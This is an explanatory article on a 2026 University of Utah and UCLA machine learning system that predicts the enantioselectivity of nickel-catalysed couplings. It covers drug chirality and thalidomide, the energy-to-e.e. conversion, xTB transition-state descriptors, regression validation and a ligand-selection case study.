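# Machine learning that predicts the handedness of molecules made for medicines: the Utah–UCLA system of 2026

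## Mirror-image molecules and the quantity the tool predicts

In February 2026 chemists at the University of Utah and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) described a machine learning system that predicts how strongly a chemical reaction will favour one mirror-image form of its product over the other. *Transferable enantioselectivity models from sparse data* (Gallarati, Bucci and colleagues, 2026) appeared online in *Nature* on 11 February and in print on 19 March. Simone Gallarati built the models, Erin Bucci ran the laboratory experiments, and Matthew Sigman at Utah and Abigail Doyle at UCLA supervised. In a news release of 11 March, *AI tool streamlines drug synthesis* (2026), the University of Utah presented the work as a possible way to make drug discovery faster and cheaper.

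### Why the handedness of a drug matters

A carbon atom with four single bonds holds its four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron. If all four differ, they can sit around the carbon in two ways, producing two molecules that are mirror images of each other. Like a left and a right hand, the two don't coincide however they are turned. Chemists call such molecules chiral and the two forms enantiomers, which they label R and S. A 50:50 mixture of the two is a racemate.

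Enantiomers are very hard to tell apart in a flask. *Development of New Stereoisomeric Drugs* (1992), the US Food and Drug Administration's policy on such molecules, describes their physical properties as essentially identical, apart from the direction they rotate polarised light. Their chemical properties are also essentially identical "except in a chiral environment", such as the human body. The body's proteins consist of amino acids of one hand, so the pocket where a drug binds is itself handed, and a drug and its mirror image fit it differently, much as right and left hands fit a right glove. According to McGill University (2026), one form of the heart drug carvedilol is a hundred times as potent as the other, and one form of naproxen relieves arthritic pain, while its mirror image does not and can poison the liver.

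The FDA policy describes several ways a drug's two enantiomers can differ or overlap in their effects. Both forms of the local anaesthetic bupivacaine have the wanted effect, while only one form of propranolol is active. One enantiomer of sotalol is a beta blocker, and the other corrects heart rhythm by a different mechanism. The policy also links the mirror-image form of levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, to a loss of white blood cells. In 1992 the FDA counted both forms of ibuprofen as anti-inflammatory, but a later review, *Chirality of New Drug Approvals (2013–2022)*, attributes the effect to the S form and reports that about 60% of the R form turns into S in the body.

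Thalidomide, the best-known example in the field and one that popular accounts often get wrong, also undergoes that kind of conversion. Manufacturers sold it as a racemate in the late 1950s. Doctors prescribed it as a sedative and, to pregnant women, for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. Blaschke and co-workers found in 1979 that only the S form caused malformations in animals, as Tokunaga, Yamamoto and colleagues recount in *Understanding the Thalidomide Chirality in Biological Processes by the Self-disproportionation of Enantiomers* (2018). Giving R alone would not have prevented the harm, because R turns into S inside the body. For this reason, the review *Chiral Switch* calls the theory that pure R would have been safe "misleading". Tokunaga and colleagues cite a half-life for this change of about 12 hours in buffer solution and about one hour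 in blood serum, so a woman who took only R would soon have had both forms in her blood.

The two forms do differ in their effects, though. *Structural basis of thalidomide enantiomer binding to cereblon* reports that S-thalidomide at a concentration of 200 micromolar severely damaged the fins of zebrafish embryos, while R-thalidomide at the same concentration caused no discernible severe defects. At 400 micromolar, S harmed more than 80% of the fish and R harmed half. Since R converts so readily to S, it is puzzling that R did not harm the animals in the 1979 experiments. Tokunaga and colleagues suggest that R and S molecules pair up into a poorly soluble solid, which removes the newly formed S from solution. In flasks, they found that a 60:40 mixture of R and S left a liquid that was up to 99% R. It remains a hypothesis that this also happens in living bodies. The 1979 experiments used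 doses of up to 400 milligrams per kilogram, equivalent to 24 grams for a 60-kilogram adult.

Regulators do not require drugs to be single enantiomers. The FDA asks manufacturers to know the proportions of the two forms in the material they test, to develop early on an assay that measures each form separately in the body, and to include a test specific to the drug's handedness in their applications. Its policy allows racemates, in particular where the two forms differ little, and calls a single form "particularly desirable" where one enantiomer has a toxic or unwanted effect and the other does not. The agency still publishes the policy as final and does not list it in *Withdrawn and Expired Guidances*, which has entries up to March 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a counterpart, *Investigation of Chiral Active Substances* (1993), whose headings range from synthesis and quality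 to clinical studies and racemates already on the market. According to the review *Stereoselective Biotransformation*, companies have shifted notably towards registering single enantiomers since 1992, although many chiral drugs in clinical use are still racemates.

For a company that develops a single form, the other form is an impurity. The FDA wants companies to limit it and to keep its level in clinical trials at or below the level in the earlier toxicity studies. The company can make a racemate, half of which is the wrong form, and separate it. Or it can find a reaction that produces mostly the right form. Chemists call the second approach asymmetric synthesis. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering non-linear effects and autocatalysis in this field, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026).

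### Metal, ligand and substrates

The asymmetric reactions that Gallarati and colleagues model need at least three ingredients: substrates, a metal atom and a ligand. The substrates are the starting molecules that the reaction joins or changes. The metal atom binds two fragments, joins them and releases the product. It is a catalyst because it can then repeat the process. The ligand is a molecule bound to the metal. If the ligand is chiral and the chemist uses only one of its enantiomers, the space around the metal becomes handed too.

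A chiral ligand changes the ratio of the products by giving their transition states different energies. A transition state is the highest-energy arrangement of atoms on the path of a reaction step, and the lower its energy, the faster the step. Without a chiral ligand or some other handed influence, the transition states that lead to the R and S products are exact mirror images. They have equal energies, so the two products form at equal rates and the result is a racemate. With a chiral ligand, one transition state resembles a right hand in a right glove and the other a left hand in a right glove. They are no longer mirror images, and groups of atoms crowd each other more in one than in the other. More of the product forms through the transition state with the lower energy. The University of Utah release gives 95% of the wanted form and 5% of the other as a typical good result.

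William Knowles, Ryoji Noyori and Barry Sharpless shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing reactions that favor one enantiomer over the other. According to McGill University, these reactions depend on a catalyst that combines a metal with a single enantiomer of a chiral compound. Knowles used such a catalyst to make pure L-dopa, the form of dopa that treats Parkinson's disease.

Finding the right ligand is the hard part. A ligand that works well for one pair of substrates may work poorly for the next, because crowding in the transition state depends on all the components together. In the nickel reactions that Gallarati and colleagues study, different substrates often need ligands from different families, and chemists spend considerable time re-optimising conditions for each new substrate. A model that predicted enantioselectivity (how strongly a reaction favours one enantiomer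 over the other) would let them test fewer ligands. They could not infer the yield from that prediction, because a reaction can give almost pure R and still convert only a tenth of the starting material.

### Two steps on nickel

All the reactions in the study use nickel and form a bond between two carbon atoms. At least one of those carbons has four single bonds in the product, so it can be the centre of handedness. In most of the reactions, the other is a flat carbon that is part of an aryl group (a benzene-type ring) or a double bond. A typical example joins an aryl iodide to styrene oxide, a small molecule with a strained three-membered ring that opens during the reaction.

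The ligands all hold the nickel through two nitrogen atoms, and they fall into five classes, each with its own skeleton:

- BiOx: two oxazoline rings joined directly
- BOX: two oxazoline rings joined through a bridge
- BiIm: two imidazole-type rings
- PyOx: a pyridine ring and an oxazoline ring
- PyIm: a pyridine ring and an imidazoline ring

Within a class, chemists vary the groups that hang from the skeleton.

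The bond forms in two steps. At the start, the nickel atom carries the ligand, the aryl or similar fragment, and a halogen atom such as bromine. The other substrate has become a carbon radical, a fragment whose carbon atom has one unpaired electron. In the first step, radical capture, the radical attaches to the nickel, forming a short-lived intermediate in which the nickel holds both carbon fragments. In the second step, reductive elimination, the two fragments bond to each other and leave the nickel as the finished product.

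A carbon radical of this kind is roughly flat, so nickel can bind it from either face, and the two faces lead to opposite enantiomers. If capture is permanent, the ratio of products depends on the two competing transition states for capture. If the radical can drop off the nickel, turn over and bind again many times before the product forms, the two versions of the intermediate keep interconverting, and the ratio depends on which of them undergoes reductive elimination more easily. Chemists call the step that fixes the ratio the selectivity-determining step.

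Either step may play this role, and changing the ligand or substrate may change which one does. This makes a general model harder to build, because descriptors (numbers that describe a structure) taken only from the geometry of reductive elimination may describe the wrong step for some reactions. Gallarati and colleagues therefore compute structures for both transition states and the intermediate between them, and fit their regression models to descriptors from all three.

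### From an energy difference to a percentage

Chemists report the outcome of an asymmetric reaction as its enantiomeric excess (e.e.), which is the percentage of one enantiomer minus the percentage of the other. A racemate has 0% e.e., a 95:5 mixture has 90%, and a pure enantiomer has 100%. The models instead predict ΔΔG‡ (read "delta delta G double dagger"), the difference in free energy between the transition states that lead to the two enantiomers, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

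A short derivation connects the two. The rate of a step falls exponentially as its energy barrier rises, so the ratio *r* of the major enantiomer to the minor one is

r = exp(ΔΔG‡ / RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The major enantiomer makes up a fraction r/(r + 1) of the product, and the minor one a fraction 1/(r + 1). Subtracting the second fraction from the first gives

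e.e. = (r − 1)/(r + 1) = tanh(ΔΔG‡ / 2RT).

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, starts at zero, climbs almost in a straight line and then flattens as it approaches 1. At 25 °C, RT is about 0.5925 kcal/mol, which chemists usually round to 0.593.

A product with 74% e.e. contains the two forms in a ratio of 87:13, so r is 6.69. The natural logarithm of 6.69 is 1.90, and multiplying by RT gives a ΔΔG‡ of 1.13 kcal/mol. For 90% e.e. the ratio is 95:5, or 19, and the same steps give 1.74 kcal/mol. Gallarati and colleagues list 1.13 and 1.73 for products with these e.e. values. Rounding the measured e.e. to a whole number is enough to explain the difference of 0.01.

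These are small energies. Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes more than 80 kcal/mol, and the whole distance between a mediocre 74% and a respectable 90% is about 0.6. A prediction therefore has to be very accurate in absolute terms before it is any use. Suppose that a model is off by 0.3 kcal/mol for the product with 74% e.e. If the true figure is 0.83 instead of 1.13, the e.e. is 60%; if it is 1.43, the e.e. is 84%. The same error has quite different consequences elsewhere on the scale, as these values for 25 °C show:

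| e.e. | Ratio of the two forms | ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | e.e. if ΔΔG‡ is off by 0.3 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50:50 | 0 | 25% in favour of either form |
| 74% | 87:13 | 1.13 | 60% to 84% |
| 90% | 95:5 | 1.74 | 84% to 94% |
| 98% | 99:1 | 2.72 | 97% to 99% |

An error of 0.3 can reverse the prediction of which enantiomer will dominate when the value is near zero. Near the top of the range, the same error hardly changes the percentage, although a drug maker may still care a good deal whether the unwanted form makes up 0.5% or 1.5% of the material.

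The conversions above hold for reactions near room temperature, because the e.e. depends on temperature through the term RT. If the energy difference stayed at 1.13 kcal/mol, the e.e. would be about 78% at 0 °C and 69% at 60 °C. In practice, ΔΔG‡ also changes somewhat with temperature.

The tool predicts ΔΔG‡ rather than e.e., although e.e. is what the chemist measures and wants. One reason is that e.e. cannot exceed 100%, while a straight-line model can easily predict 110%. ΔΔG‡ has no such ceiling. Separate influences on a transition state, such as a bulkier group or a different charge, also add up at least roughly as energies, which suits a linear regression because it is a sum of contributions. Chemists don't measure ΔΔG‡ directly in these experiments. They separate and measure the two enantiomers, work out the e.e. and convert it to ΔΔG‡. If a single step fixes the ratio, the result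 is the energy difference for that step. If capture and elimination both affect the ratio, the result is an effective figure that blends the two.

### How to judge a prediction

Tests of the system repeatedly use two statistics. One is the mean absolute error, or MAE, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured values, regardless of direction. It has the same units as the predicted quantity, so it can be converted to e.e. with the arithmetic above. The MAEs that Gallarati and colleagues report are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 kcal/mol. Individual errors vary around the average, so with an MAE of 0.2 kcal/mol, some predictions will miss by 0.4 or more.

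R² indicates how well the predictions follow the differences among the measured values. As usually defined, it compares the model's errors with those made by predicting the average measured value every time. A model with no errors has an R² of 1, one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R².

A model can have a low MAE and still have a poor R², as a made-up example shows. Four ligands have measured values of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 kcal/mol, and a model predicts 0.8, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6. The MAE is 0.15 and R² is 0.88, which are both good. Now suppose the measured values are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and the model makes the same four errors. The MAE is still 0.15, but R² falls to −1 because the errors are now large relative to the differences between the ligands. The predictions still give a chemist a rough idea of the e.e. to expect,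 but they put the ligands in the wrong order, so they don't help in picking the best one. Choosing a ligand is mostly ranking, so a low MAE alone is weak evidence that a model will help.

A model with enough adjustable terms can closely fit the reactions it was trained on and still fail on others, so statistics calculated from the training data are weak evidence that it will predict new results well. Out-of-sample prediction is a more informative test. The model predicts the result for a ligand, substrate or reaction absent from its training data, and researchers compare the prediction with experiment.

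Out-of-sample tests vary widely in difficulty. The easiest uses a new ligand that differs from ones in the training data by a single side group. A new pair of substrates is harder, and a ligand from a class absent from the training data is harder still. The hardest test uses a reaction whose substrate and ligand class are both new to the model. An MAE of 0.2 kcal/mol would be unremarkable in the easiest test and impressive in the hardest.

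## How the tool turns a reaction into numbers

A linear regression works from a table in which each row is a reaction with a measured e.e. and each column is a descriptor, such as an angle or a charge. Most of what is new in Gallarati and colleagues' system is in the descriptors. The regression itself is an ordinary one that multiplies each descriptor by a coefficient and adds up the results.

### Why the ligand alone is not enough

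Filling the columns takes the least computation when they describe only the ligand. A chemist computes the structure of the free ligand, or of the ligand on a nickel atom with two fluorines as placeholders, and measures its bulk and charges. Each ligand needs only one calculation, which can be reused for every reaction. This can work well within a single reaction. *Reaction-agnostic featurization of bidentate ligands for Bayesian ridge regression of enantioselectivity* describes a general set of ligand descriptors that predicts the enantioselectivity of four metal-catalysed reactions, with only a limited number of data points for each.

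If the table describes only the ligand, two reactions with the same ligand and different substrates have identical rows, so the model has to predict the same e.e. for both. In the coupling of styrene oxides with aryl iodides, however, one ligand gave 89% e.e. for the standard product and 74% for another.

Chemists can describe the substrates separately and add those columns to the table. Sigman's group did this in earlier work and could then predict results for new ligand skeletons and new types of substrate. Gallarati and colleagues call the approach "data hungry". Some columns give the size of the ligand and others the size of the substrate, but none shows how closely the two approach each other during the reaction. The regression can infer this only from many tested combinations, and few are available early in a project. Separate descriptors also work poorly when the selectivity-determining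 step changes from one substrate to the next.

A transition state contains the ligand and both substrates, so its structure shows how they fit together. Chemists usually compute this structure with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method that calculates a molecule's energy from its electron density. Other groups have trained regressions on transition states from DFT. A large set of ligands requires too much computation, because each ligand can adopt many shapes and each shape needs its own optimisation. Some researchers save time by fixing the lengths of the bonds that form or break and relaxing only the rest of the structure. Gallarati and colleagues object that this limits the use of physically meaningful descriptors.

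The team optimises the whole transition state with a much faster method, GFN2-xTB, or xTB for short. It replaces the slowest parts of a quantum-chemical calculation with simple formulas whose parameters its developers fitted in advance. The team says that switching from DFT to xTB cuts the time for these optimisations from months to days.

xTB is far too crude to give ΔΔG‡ by simple subtraction of two energies. Rasmussen and Jensen (2020), in *Fast and automatic estimation of transition state structures*, compared its energy barriers with those from DFT for 91 reactions of small molecules. The average error was between 15 and 19 kcal/mol, depending on the run. For the seven reactions with DFT barriers below 30 kcal/mol it was still about 5. Some of that error comes from their shortcut, which reads the barrier off a rough path between the starting material and the product. Some would also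 cancel between two similar transition states. But the difference between a mediocre and a good ligand is about half a kilocalorie, and an error ten times that size leaves a lot to cancel.

The Utah–UCLA system takes shapes and charges from the xTB structures instead of making the subtraction. A regression fitted to measured e.e. values then relates these shapes and charges to ΔΔG‡. If xTB makes a certain bond too long by the same amount in every structure, the prediction is unaffected because the constant in the regression absorbs the shift. Errors that differ from ligand to ligand do affect the prediction, and only a test against experiments can show how much.

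### Building the structures

The pipeline starts from templates, which are transition states and intermediates that the chemists have already computed. For a transition state, they need at least two templates, one that leads to the R product and one that leads to the S product. A program called AaronTools places each ligand from a library on the templates. It can also swap parts of the substrates, so one set of templates works for many combinations of ligand and substrate. The choice of templates also fixes the mechanism, so if a reaction follows a path for which the chemists have no template, all the later steps use the wrong structures.

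A ligand with flexible side groups can take many shapes, or conformers, by rotating about its single bonds. A second program, Molassembler, converts each template into a graph, a list of atoms and the bonds between them. From the graph it generates about 250 conformers and converts them back into three-dimensional coordinates, keeping the atoms next to the nickel in a sensible arrangement. Other programs find conformers by simulating the motion of the atoms, which takes much longer. For a library of 29 ligands, Molassembler produced about 10,000 rough structures for reductive elimination in just over three minutes.

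These structures are guesses, and improving them is the slow part of the work. xTB first relaxes each one with key distances fixed, such as those between the nickel and the two carbons that will join. The pipeline then removes the constraints, and Gaussian 16, a quantum-chemistry program, adjusts the positions of all the atoms using energies and forces from xTB. This second stage uses a spin-polarised version of xTB, which better accounts for unpaired electrons, which nickel has in several of the states in these reactions.

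The optimisation ends at a different kind of point for an intermediate than for a transition state. If energy is height on a landscape, an intermediate lies at the bottom of a valley, where any small movement leads uphill. A transition state lies at a mountain pass, where the energy falls both forwards and backwards along the reaction path and rises in every other direction.

Vibrational frequencies distinguish intermediates from transition states. In an intermediate, every displacement produces a restoring force, so every vibration has an ordinary frequency. In a transition state, one displacement produces a force that pushes the structure further away. The formula for the frequency of that motion contains the square root of a negative number, so chemists call the frequency imaginary. The pipeline keeps intermediates that have no imaginary frequency and transition states that have exactly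 one, of the right magnitude.

A count of imaginary frequencies is a weak filter by itself. In one run by Rasmussen and Jensen, all 83 correct transition states had exactly one imaginary frequency, but so did seven of the eight wrong ones. A wrong structure can be a valid transition state for another reaction. The Utah–UCLA pipeline should accept wrong structures less often, because it starts from templates that resemble the right structure and also checks the magnitude of the frequency. Rasmussen and Jensen used a stricter test, in which a program follows the path downhill from the transition state in both directions and compares the two end points with the intended starting material and product.

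Many of the surviving structures are near-duplicates, so a clustering program selects as many distinct ones as it needs to cover the range of shapes within an energy window of 10 kcal/mol. The pipeline then calculates the energy of each selected structure once with ωB97X-3c, a fast, recent variant of DFT, leaving the atoms where xTB put them. Gallarati and colleagues describe this variant as on par with standard DFT methods that need many times as much computing time. A single energy calculation is also much faster than an optimisation, which needs a new calculation after every movement of the atoms.

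More accurate energies matter at this step because they determine each conformer's weight in the averages that follow. At 25 °C, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes that weight more than fivefold.

In the study's largest job, the team optimised about 70,000 geometries for 195 ligands in one reaction. This took about two weeks, or some 14 ligands a day.

### Measuring the structures

For each combination of ligand and substrates, the pipeline measures the two transition states and the intermediate between them. It takes descriptors only from the part that all the molecules share, which includes the nickel, the two nitrogen atoms that hold it and the two carbons that will join. Each column of the data table therefore describes the same feature in every row, whichever side groups the ligand carries.

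Some descriptors are simple geometric measurements, such as bond lengths and the angle at the nickel between the two nitrogens. Others, such as percent buried volume, measure how crowded the space around an atom is. A program draws an imaginary sphere around the atom and calculates what percentage of it the surrounding atoms fill. Nolan and Cavallo introduced the measure for a family of bulky ligands, with the metal at the centre of the sphere, according to *Predictive and mechanistic multivariate linear regression models for reaction development* (Santiago, Guo and Sigman, 2018). Gallarati and colleagues also centre spheres on other atoms, including the carbons of the substrates.

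The radius of the sphere changes what the buried volume measures. A carbon–carbon single bond is about 1.5 ångströms long (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A sphere with a radius of 2.0 ångströms around a carbon atom therefore contains little beyond the atom's immediate neighbours, and its buried volume depends mostly on how near they are. A sphere with a radius of 4.0 ångströms has eight times the volume and reaches the side groups of the ligand.

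Sterimol values describe the shape of a group as well as its size. L is the group's length along the bond that attaches it, and B1 and B5 are its smallest and largest widths, measured outwards from the bond axis at a right angle. A flat benzene ring has a small B1 and a large B5, whereas a tert-butyl group, which is closer to a ball, is wide in every direction. An older measure, the Charton value, treats every group as a sphere. Santiago and colleagues describe a case where it failed to account for the enantioselectivity that lopsided groups produced, while a model with B1 and L succeeded.

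The electronic descriptors include the charges on individual atoms, the distribution of unpaired electrons and the energies of the outermost orbitals. Electrons in a molecule form a continuous cloud, so any division of it among the atoms, and therefore each atom's charge, is partly arbitrary. Santiago and colleagues consider a charge of this kind "hardly a proper quantum chemical property" and want experimental evidence before anyone relies on it.

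Each property's value varies between conformers, so the pipeline summarizes it with four numbers. These are the minimum, the maximum, the value in the lowest-energy conformer and the Boltzmann average, all taken from conformers with free energies within 5 kcal/mol of the lowest. The average weights each conformer in proportion to exp(−G/RT), where G is its free energy above the lowest, so lower-energy conformers count more.

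A made-up example shows how the four values differ. A transition state has three conformers at 0, 0.5 and 2.0 kcal/mol, with buried volumes of 40%, 46% and 60% around some atom. At 25 °C their shares of the total weight are 68%, 29% and 2%. The Boltzmann average is 42%, the minimum and the lowest-energy value are both 40%, and the maximum is 60%. The maximum comes from a conformer that hardly contributes to the average. It can still be informative because it indicates how far a flexible ligand can swing into the space around the atom. But it is less robust than the average, because a conformer at the edge of the 5 kcal/mol window can set it despite having about 1/4,600 of the weight of the lowest-energy one.

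Gallarati and colleagues list 189 geometric and steric properties and 75 electronic ones for each structure, but the 189 very probably includes the 75. They also give a total of 756 values, which is exactly four for each of 189 properties, whereas four for each of 264 would make 1,056. A second total in the same article fits this reading too. For their first model with varying substrates, the team kept only the Boltzmann average of each electronic property, and the minimum, maximum and average of each steric one. With three structures per reaction, this gave 1,251 columns, or 417 per structure. If 75 of the 189 properties are electronic, the other 114 are geometric or steric, and 3 × 114 + 75 = 417.

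### Choosing a few descriptors from hundreds

A model fitted to a table with 1,251 columns and a few dozen rows can easily overfit. The 756 values from a single structure alone form about 72 million sets of three. With 29 measured reactions, some of those sets will match the results closely by chance but fail to predict the result for the next ligand.

Santiago and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a model should have fewer than a third as many descriptors as data points, which allows up to nine for 29 reactions. This limits the number of descriptors in the final equation, but the danger here also comes from the number available to choose from. Gallarati and colleagues use only three or four descriptors in each equation and take further precautions in the search.

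For the models that combine all three structures, an algorithm called Boruta first narrows down the columns in the table. It adds a copy of every column with the values in random order, so any relation between a copy and the measured results is due to chance. Boruta then repeatedly trains a large collection of decision trees on the whole table and keeps the original columns that are regularly more useful than the best shuffled one.

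The final choice relies on cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back some of the data, fit a model to the rest and predict what they held back. In the simplest form, they leave out one reaction at a time. Lau, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Ni/Photoredox-Catalyzed Enantioselective Cross-Electrophile Coupling of Styrene Oxides with Aryl Iodides*, point out that this can make a model look better than it is, because each fit still uses almost all the data. Cross-validation can also mislead if chemists choose the best three descriptors using all 29 ligands and only then leave ligands out, because every omitted ligand has already influenced the choice.

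Lau and colleagues, whose scheme the 2026 study reuses, avoid this with two nested loops. The outer loop sets aside part of the data as a test. The inner loop divides the remainder again and uses only that remainder to compare combinations of descriptors. The best combination is then used to predict the results in the test part. The procedure repeats with other divisions, each arranged so that the parts cover a similar range of results. Lau and colleagues choose the combination that comes first most often in the outer loop, because one that did well by chance is unlikely to keep doing so when the test ligands change.

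Both teams compare finished models with 5 × 2 cross-validation. They split the data in half five different ways, and for each split they train a model on each half and test it on the other, which gives ten test errors. With 29 ligands, each model trains on only 14 or 15, so the test is fairly severe. But the errors are probably somewhat smaller than they would be on new ligands, because the same 29 reactions also guided the choice of descriptors.

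Several combinations of descriptors often do about equally well, so Gallarati and colleagues keep an ensemble of equations for data with varying substrates. Their first such model averages the predictions of five equations with four descriptors each, weighted according to the equations' test errors. Santiago and colleagues had already noted that averaging several reliable models can make predictions more accurate.

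The spread of the individual predictions serves as an estimate of uncertainty. If five equations predict 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 kcal/mol for a new ligand, the standard deviation is below 0.1. If they predict 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the average is again 1.2, but the standard deviation is above 0.4 and the chemist has reason to trust the average less. A narrow spread does not guarantee accuracy, because all five equations come from the same data. If those data contain nothing like the new ligand, the equations can agree closely and all be wrong.

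The later case studies add nonlinear combinations of descriptors and an optimiser that proposes the next experiments, but both use the same kinds of column as input.

### The test on 29 ligands

To test whether xTB structures are good enough, Gallarati and colleagues revisited a reaction from Doyle's laboratory. Lau and colleagues had joined styrene oxide to an aryl iodide using a nickel catalyst and a second, light-activated catalyst. Both enantiomers of the styrene oxide gave a product with 91% e.e., as expected if both turn into the same flat radical. The team ran the reaction with 20 BiOx ligands and nine BiIm ligands and fitted regressions to the results.

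Those regressions used three increasingly realistic kinds of DFT structure. Adjusted R², which lowers R² for each descriptor in the equation so that useless terms don't improve the score, was 0.68 for the free ligand and 0.69 for the ligand on nickel with two fluorines. It was 0.74 for the ligand on nickel with an aryl group and a chlorine, which resembles a real stage of the reaction. None of the three structures contained the styrene oxide.

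In 2026 the team computed xTB descriptors for the same three structures, and also for the two transition states and the intermediate. This design sensibly separates the effect of a method that needs less computation from the effect of a more relevant structure. The xTB models predicted well, and those based on structures closer to the real reaction did better. The best model used the transition state for reductive elimination and had an average adjusted R² of 0.83.

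Gallarati and colleagues compare this with an average of 0.66 for the free ligand with DFT. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since the strongest of the 2021 models reached 0.74. The new model halves the unexplained variation relative to the average, but reduces it by only about a third relative to the strongest model. Based on its statistical tests, the team claims an improvement over the DFT models of the free ligand and of the complex with two fluorines, but not over the model of the complex with the aryl group. Matching that model would still be useful, because xTB takes much less computation.

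The model's root mean square error (RMSE) in the 5 × 2 test was 0.18 kcal/mol, with a standard deviation of 0.02. RMSE is similar to mean absolute error but gives large misses more weight, because it squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root. For a ligand with a true ΔΔG‡ of 1.16 kcal/mol (75% e.e.), a miss of 0.18 puts the prediction at 68% or 81%. The model is accurate enough to separate poor ligands from good ones, but it will often fail to pick the better of two good ones. This test is also the easiest kind for the system, because the substrates are fixed and the two ligand classes are closely related.

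Descriptors based on the mechanism have also helped predict whether a reaction will work at all under standard conditions. In *Mechanism-based features*, they improved balanced accuracy, which weights successful and failed reactions equally, by up to 14% when there was little training data. The study does not cover enantioselectivity, so it supports the general usefulness of such descriptors but not the figures for nickel.

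### Reading the equation

The best model for the 29 ligands is short enough to work through by hand:

ΔΔG‡ = 1.16 − 0.11 η + 0.25 V₁ − 0.26 V₂

All three descriptors are Boltzmann averages for the transition state of reductive elimination. η is the hardness, which is the energy gap between the highest orbital that holds electrons and the lowest empty one. A large gap means the structure resists the transfer of electrons. V₁ is the percent buried volume within 2.0 ångströms of C1, the carbon of the aryl group that forms the new bond. V₂ is the percent buried volume within 4.0 ångströms of C2, the carbon from the styrene oxide that becomes the centre of handedness.

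The descriptors are normalised. For each one, the team subtracted the average over the ligands and divided by the standard deviation, so 0 stands for an average ligand and 1 for a ligand one standard deviation above it. This puts an energy gap and a volume on the same scale and makes the coefficients comparable. The equation then gives these values, with the e.e. calculated for 25 °C:

| Ligand | ΔΔG‡ (kcal/mol) | e.e. |
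|---|---|---|
| Average in all three descriptors | 1.16 | 75% |
| Hardness one standard deviation higher | 1.05 | 71% |
| Buried volume at C1 one standard deviation higher | 1.41 | 83% |
| Buried volume at C2 one standard deviation higher | 0.90 | 64% |
| Both buried volumes one standard deviation higher | 1.15 | 75% |
| All three one standard deviation in the favourable direction | 1.78 | 91% |

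More crowding at both carbons barely changes the e.e., because the two coefficients almost cancel. The equation therefore doesn't support the simple advice to use a bulkier ligand. Crowding matters when it is close to the aryl carbon but not in the wider space around the other carbon. Chemists may not be able to make a ligand that changes one without the other, so the last row of the table may describe a ligand that cannot exist.

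The equation does not necessarily explain why the reaction favours one enantiomer, because an earlier model of the same 29 ligands in the same reaction led to a different explanation. Lau and colleagues' best model used three electronic descriptors: the charges on the nitrogen atoms, the charges on certain carbons next to the rings, and the polarisability, or how easily the electron cloud distorts. They concluded that the ligands differ mainly in their electronic character and much less in their bulk. In the 2026 equation, two of the three descriptors measure crowding, and each has more than twice the coefficient of the electronic one.

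The two accounts may be compatible. Lau and colleagues proposed that ligands which donate more electrons shift the transition state along the reaction path, and they cited an older manganese-catalysed reaction in which a later, more product-like transition state gave higher selectivity. In a later transition state for reductive elimination, the two carbons would be closer together, so atoms would fill more of a small sphere around C1. The buried volume at C1 could then reflect an electronic effect, but this is a guess that the regression cannot test. Gallarati and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the negative coefficient for hardness. Faster reductive elimination may go with better selectivity, or ligands which donate more electrons may give a higher e.e.

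Such ambiguity is common in models of this kind. Descriptors of the same molecules tend to rise and fall together, so one can often replace another with little loss of accuracy. When two closely related descriptors appear in the same equation, their coefficients can also become unreliable, and the useful information may be in the difference between them. Santiago and colleagues conclude that descriptors can help explain a mechanism only if chemists already have a hypothesis about it. In keeping with this, Lau and colleagues followed their model with experiments at different temperatures, which separate the contributions of heat and entropy to ΔΔG‡, and with DFT calculations of the reaction path.

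In the benchmark, the model based on reductive elimination predicted significantly better than the one based on radical capture (P = 0.011). Gallarati and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could indicate indirectly which step fixes the ratio of enantiomers. This result agrees with the DFT work of 2021, but the team already knew from that work that reductive elimination was the selectivity-determining step. The review *Metal-Catalyzed Enantioconvergent Transformations* gives the energy difference between that step's competing transition states as 1.7 kcal/mol. For a reaction without such calculations, a better fit from one transition state would be a reason to investigate that step first, but not proof that it fixes the ratio, because both transition states contain the same ligand and substrates and many of their descriptors are bound to overlap.

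## Finding a better ligand for one difficult product

The 29-ligand benchmark used a single pair of substrates. In practice, chemists often need a ligand for a different pair that gave a disappointing e.e. with the standard ligand. In their first case study, Gallarati and colleagues used published results for the same reaction to look for better ligands for two products made from such pairs.

### Why the published data form an L

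Chemists who develop an asymmetric reaction usually work in two stages. They first test many ligands on one convenient pair of substrates, the model pair. They then use the best ligand with many other substrates to show how widely the reaction works. Chemists call these results the substrate scope.

Lau and colleagues developed the coupling of styrene oxides with aryl iodides in this way. They compared several common ligand classes on the model pair, found the BiOx ligands promising, and went on to BiIm ligands because of their similar structure. One of these, L6, gave the model product (product 3) with 89% e.e., and they used it to make 23 other products. In a grid of ligands and products, the results fill one column and one row, which together form an L:

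| Ligand | Product 3 (model pair) | Product 16 | Product 23 | 21 other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ● | | | |
| L2 | ● | | | |
| 26 other ligands | ● | | | |
| L6 | ● 89% e.e. | ● 78% e.e. | ● 74% e.e. | ● |

The column holds 29 results and the rest of the row another 23, so together they fill 52 of the grid's 696 cells (29 × 24), or about 7%. They are also a selective sample, because aryl iodides with a group right next to the iodine gave only traces of product and so have no e.e. values in the scope.

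The alternative is to test every combination of a few ligands and substrates. DeLano, Dibrell and colleagues tested six chloroesters against five BiOx ligands in *Nickel-catalyzed asymmetric reductive cross-coupling of a-chloroesters with (hetero)aryl iodides* (2021). Sigman's group fitted a regression to 20 of the results and tested it on five more. The regression reached an R² of 0.86 with only two descriptors, the minimum width of the ligand and the length of the chloroester. But most teams don't run the experiments needed for a complete grid, and a grid of 29 ligands and 24 products would need hundreds.

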